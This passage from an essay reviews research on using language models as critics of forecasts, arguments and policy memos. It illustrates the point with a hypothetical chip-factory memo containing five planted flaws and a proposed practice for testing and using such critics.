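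In the part of the data that had human ratings, those ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores of the same explanations. Human ratings rose with the length of the explanation, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a second, independent data set, people judged the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model did, but judged the accuracy of forecasters less well.

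This is the best evidence that a model can judge reasoning about an uncertain future, but a score doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. Karvetski and colleagues used forecasts on 368 questions with known outcomes to work out how much weight each pattern deserved, which a ministry with a dozen past decisions couldn't do.

*The Forecast Critic* (2025) had models judge sales forecasts, which are closer to a business plan. The share of forecasts they called unreasonable ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude Opus 4, so how much criticism a company gets depends largely on which model it uses. Every model also accepted some forecasts that turned out to be very wrong.

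Another approach simulates late feedback by using past events. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) ask a model 345 questions, each with a past date, and allow it only the evidence available by then. They score the probability it gives and the sources it uses, and compare its account of causes with a map of events drawn up in hindsight. The same method could work for old policy memos, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into such tests in many ways, and that it is hard to infer real forecasting ability from a good score.

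### Fallacies and critical questions

Researchers who study everyday argument have catalogued its common patterns, called schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. If someone argues that you don't need sunscreen in May because Dr. Smith says so, the questions include whether Dr. Smith is an expert on skin and whether other experts agree. The argument is sound if the answers are good, but it is a fallacious appeal to authority if Dr. Smith is an economist.

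A critic that recognizes an argument's pattern without asking the questions that test it will object to both the sound and the flawed versions. Ordinary fallacy tests hardly ever catch this mistake. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators examined 183 items that four such tests label as not fallacious. Only 3 were sound arguments that use the same pattern as a fallacy. Most of the rest used unrelated patterns or weren't arguments.

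Singh and colleagues had a model write sound arguments that resemble fallacies, and human annotators judged 67 of a sample of 72 to be valid. Claude Sonnet 5 called 37.6% of these look-alikes fallacies, compared with 24.1% of one test's ordinary non-fallacious items. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not for the type, Sonnet 5 flagged the look-alikes 7.7 points less often than the ordinary items. The raw rates therefore depend heavily on the prompt. A steadier result is that Sonnet 5 applied the name of a particular fallacy to arguments that resemble it 31 points more often than to equally careful arguments built on another pattern. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have made them less accurate.

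Strategy memos contain many legitimate arguments that resemble fallacies, such as appeals to experts, appeals to precedent and warnings about where a policy might lead. A critic that calls such a warning a "slippery slope" has only identified the type of argument, and would be more useful if it identified which step in the predicted chain of events is weak.

Critics can also ask the questions directly. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions and had journalists who specialize in misinformation label about 5,000 questions about the passages. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. None of the 11 models tested averaged more than 57% useful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest, often defaulted to asking what evidence supports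 a given claim.

There was some improvement in a 2025 competition, in which 13 teams built systems to write three questions about each of 34 passages (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). The best system's questions were useful 67.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Each system wrote only 102 questions, so the margin of error is about nine points either way.

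The winning team had GPT-4o write eight questions and then choose three of them. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) also tested two smaller models, one to write the questions and one to choose. The chosen questions were useful 59.3% of the time, against 55.9% for a random choice and 93.5% for a perfect one. The eight questions nearly always included the good ones, but the second model was barely better than chance at recognizing them. GiveWell found the same with its critiques. Calvo Figueras and Agerri also asked models to label questions as useful or not, and the models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance, while two trained journalists reached 0.54.

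Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, as do those tested in *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which combines 46 tasks from 33 older data sets on argument. The tasks include naming fallacies and choosing the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. GPT-4.1 did best overall. The models were worst at judging the quality of an argument, which was also the skill where larger models gained least over smaller ones. The strongest models of 2026 have not been tested on *ArgBench*.

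A model used as a critic may also be persuaded by the argument it is meant to examine. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and kept only those where a model answered correctly and then rejected a false claim made without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 withstood fake appeals to authority only 39% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 withstood fallacies 90% of the time, averaged across all kinds, so newer models may largely avoid the problem. But these were factual questions, and a model has no settled answer to defend on a strategic question such as whether to subsidize a factory.

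### A memo with five flaws

Suppose an official sends this memo to a minister.

1. Last year a chip shortage stopped our car plants for six weeks. The government should pay $6 billion towards a chip factory in the north-east.
2. The factory would employ 3,000 people, so the subsidy comes to $200,000 per job.
3. Eight of the ten regions abroad that opened a chip factory after 2005 have since grown faster than their country as a whole. A factory would therefore speed up growth in the north-east.
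4. Our main rival supplies 70% of our chips. The factory could sell everything it makes at today's prices, which would cut that share to 40%.
5. A site near the capital would be ready two years sooner, but jobs in the north-east matter more than an earlier end to our dependence.
6. If we do not build the factory, we will remain at our rival's mercy.

Paragraph 2 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing $6 billion by 3,000 jobs gives $2 million per job, ten times the stated figure. The closest evidence is from step-by-step solutions and audits of published papers, where models are strong and a reader can check an objection in seconds. A user can rely on a current model to catch this error, but that would be less certain if the figure came from linked spreadsheets, which the models GiveWell used in 2025 could not handle well.

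In paragraph 3, the official infers a cause from a correlation. Companies may build factories in regions that are already doing well and would have grown anyway. GiveWell's malnutrition critique is a close match, since it also explained an apparent effect by what would have happened without the program. On Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark of errors in policy evaluations, the best recall had reached 99% by July 2026. So it is reasonable to rely on a model to raise this objection and to suggest checking whether the eight regions were already growing faster before their factories opened. It is less safe to let the model decide what effect the factories had, because *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that models judging the effects of policies fail systematically when the true finding is counter-intuitive.

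The phrase "at today's prices" in paragraph 4 depends on the unstated premise that the rival will not respond. If a chip costs $9 to make and sells for $10, a 15% price cut by the rival turns a profit of $1 into a loss of 50 cents, and the factory may need a new subsidy every year. Ling and colleagues found that small models were worse at noticing missing conditions than invalid steps. But the critical-question experiments suggest that a model will often ask something useful about the assumption, and GiveWell's models raised the possibility that officials would invest less in response to free dispensers.

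A model can be trusted to ask how the rival will respond, but someone who knows the rival needs to check its answer. The invented focus groups show that a model may make up evidence when it has none. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test of how well models understand public policy, found that they tend to misread the motives behind a policy or rely on surface cues.

The evidence gives least support for using a model to criticize paragraph 5, which weighs jobs against secure supply. The closest evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues' tests of rated arguments, where the experts themselves sometimes disagreed when a critique rested on an intuition. No test measures whether a model can weigh a two-year delay against jobs in a poor region, and there may be no right answer. But a model could point out that the memo begins by justifying the $6 billion with a chip shortage, then treats ending the dependence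 as the less important goal. Any reader can confirm that these two passages conflict, though choosing between the goals is the minister's job.

In paragraph 6, the official ignores alternatives such as stockpiling chips or signing long contracts with suppliers in friendly countries, either of which might cost far less than $6 billion. GiveWell's prompt asked for "overlooked factors", but none of the 17 critiques its researchers kept proposed a different program. Models can list many alternatives, but deciding which ones deserve a serious look is more like choosing between research proposals, where the best model in the TASTE experiment agreed with experts only 60% of the time. A user should therefore treat the list as options for someone to cost, and give little weight to its order.

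### The inference from the tests to strategy

The case for using models as critics of strategy depends on an argument with several premises:

1. Models find many of the flaws in texts that have an answer key.
2. Strategic analyses fail through flaws of the same kinds.
3. Skill at finding flaws carries over to texts without an answer key.
4. Readers can tell a model's good objections from its bad ones.
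5. Decisions improve when people act on the good objections.

The first premise is well supported, especially for 2026 models. The main objection is that researchers choose the flaws, often common kinds that a critic can find with a checklist. This weakens the premise for unusual errors, but strategy memos contain plenty of ordinary errors too.

The second premise is only partly true. A wrong division or a hasty causal claim in a memo is no different from one in a paper. But many strategies fail because of something the memo leaves out, such as a rival's price cut, or because the author gave a true consideration the wrong weight. Even for GiveWell's heavily quantitative work, most of the useful critiques concerned facts outside the reports, such as how heat in shipping containers affects insecticide. Finding such a flaw takes knowledge and imagination more than careful reading.

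The most disputed question is whether models' skill at finding flaws carries over to strategic analysis. Cooper and colleagues argue that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because training depends on reliable feedback. They cite a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found AI agents exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify but significantly worse than human experts in judgment. If training mostly rewards checkable answers, the skill is among the least likely to carry over to strategy memos, whose conclusions are hard to check.

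However, models' scores on Cooper and colleagues' index, which rests mostly on expert-rated arguments, have risen steadily since late 2024. If skill from mathematics and code didn't carry over at all, and developers had no good way to train judgment directly, these scores should have stayed flat. Part of the improvement may come from recognizing the style of a good critique, and judging critiques is not the same as finding flaws. Nobody has measured how much of the skill carries over to strategy, but it seems likely that some does, but less than scores in mathematics would suggest.

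The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. GiveWell's staff could discard 85% of the critiques in about an hour because they knew the subject. A minister's adviser who reads 15 fluent objections to a chip factory may not know which ones a specialist would dismiss. Jain and colleagues found that people often followed a model's verdict when it was wrong, and the human raters in the forecasting tournament rewarded long explanations. Readers without the relevant knowledge will probably make similar mistakes.

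There is almost no evidence that better criticism leads to better decisions. GiveWell's human red team moved tens of millions of dollars, and its staff believe the changes were improvements, but no one can compare them with what would have happened otherwise. A critique can also do harm. If it leads the official to fix the arithmetic and add a paragraph on alternatives, the memo will look more careful but still assume that the rival will do nothing.

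The argument therefore gives good reason to have a model check the memo for errors that a reader can confirm, fair reason to have it suggest questions and alternatives, and little reason to accept its overall verdict on whether to build the factory.

### A working practice

The table lists steps a team could take with a draft like the memo. Hardly any have been tested on strategic analysis.

| Step | Evidence from elsewhere | Status for strategic analysis |
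|---|---|---|
| Use a separate critic that did not write the draft | Models miss errors in their own replies that they correct in a user's message; a second model chose slightly better critical questions | Inferred, and the gain may be small |
| Ask for flaws in a form that a reader can check | Audits held up best when flags came with a counterexample or conflicting passages | Inferred |
| Test the critic on planted flaws and sound controls | Experiments with code, papers and short arguments | Inferred; the method itself is well tested |
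| Give disputed flags to a specialist | GiveWell's staff filtered the critiques of their own research | Tested informally, in one organization |
| Turn predictions into dated forecasts | Forecasting tournaments | Inferred |

The separate critic should get the draft as a third party's work, in a new conversation without saved notes, because models that weren't trained to recheck their own answers rarely benefit from doing so. A model from another company may have fewer of the same blind spots, though it will probably share some.

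To make an objection checkable, a critic should name the passage, state the problem and say what would prove the objection wrong. "The analysis underestimates geopolitical risk" does none of these. A better objection would be: "Paragraph 4 assumes that the rival keeps its price at $10. Below $9 the factory loses money on each chip. This objection fails if carmakers have signed contracts at a fixed price." A reader can then look for the contracts. The critic should also be free to report no flaws, because the models in Drucker and Mahowald's study produced mostly bad counterexamples when required to object in every round.

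This format suits objections that can be checked, such as an arithmetic error or a rival's price cut, but not judgments such as how to weigh jobs against security. A team that drops every objection it can't check will lose some of the most important ones, so it should list the ones it can't check separately, as questions for the decision-maker. GiveWell found in 2025 that asking for heavy citations at the start produced worse critiques, and it got better results by asking for sources only when a critique looked promising.

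To test the critic, the team can take old memos and plant flaws like the five above, for instance by changing a total, deleting a stated assumption or removing an alternative that the original considered. It should also add sound passages that resemble flawed ones, such as a causal claim that rules out the obvious other explanations, because a critic that only recognizes patterns will object to those too. Small tests give imprecise estimates of recall. A critic that finds eight of ten planted flaws could have a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Sound controls are also hard to find in strategy, so short passages are better than whole memos, provided people on both sides of the question accept their reasoning.

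The specialist's time is usually scarce, so the size of the decision should determine how much of it to use. If 30% of flags are worth pursuing, an hour spent reading 15 of them yields four or five good ones. That is well worth the hour for a $6 billion subsidy, even if most of the flags are wrong, but not for a routine report. The specialist should also see at least a sample of the flags the team rejected, since a team defending its own plan has a motive to reject good ones.

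Dated forecasts provide the feedback that strategic analysis otherwise lacks. The official could forecast a 60% chance that the rival's share of supply will be below 50% in 2032, and a 30% chance that the rival will cut its prices by at least 15% within a year of the factory's opening. The critic could give its own probabilities for the same events. A single forecast is almost no evidence of who reasons better, as the weak correlation for single forecasts suggests. But a ministry that recorded a few hundred forecasts, including many that resolve within a year, could find out whether its critic's objections predict anything.
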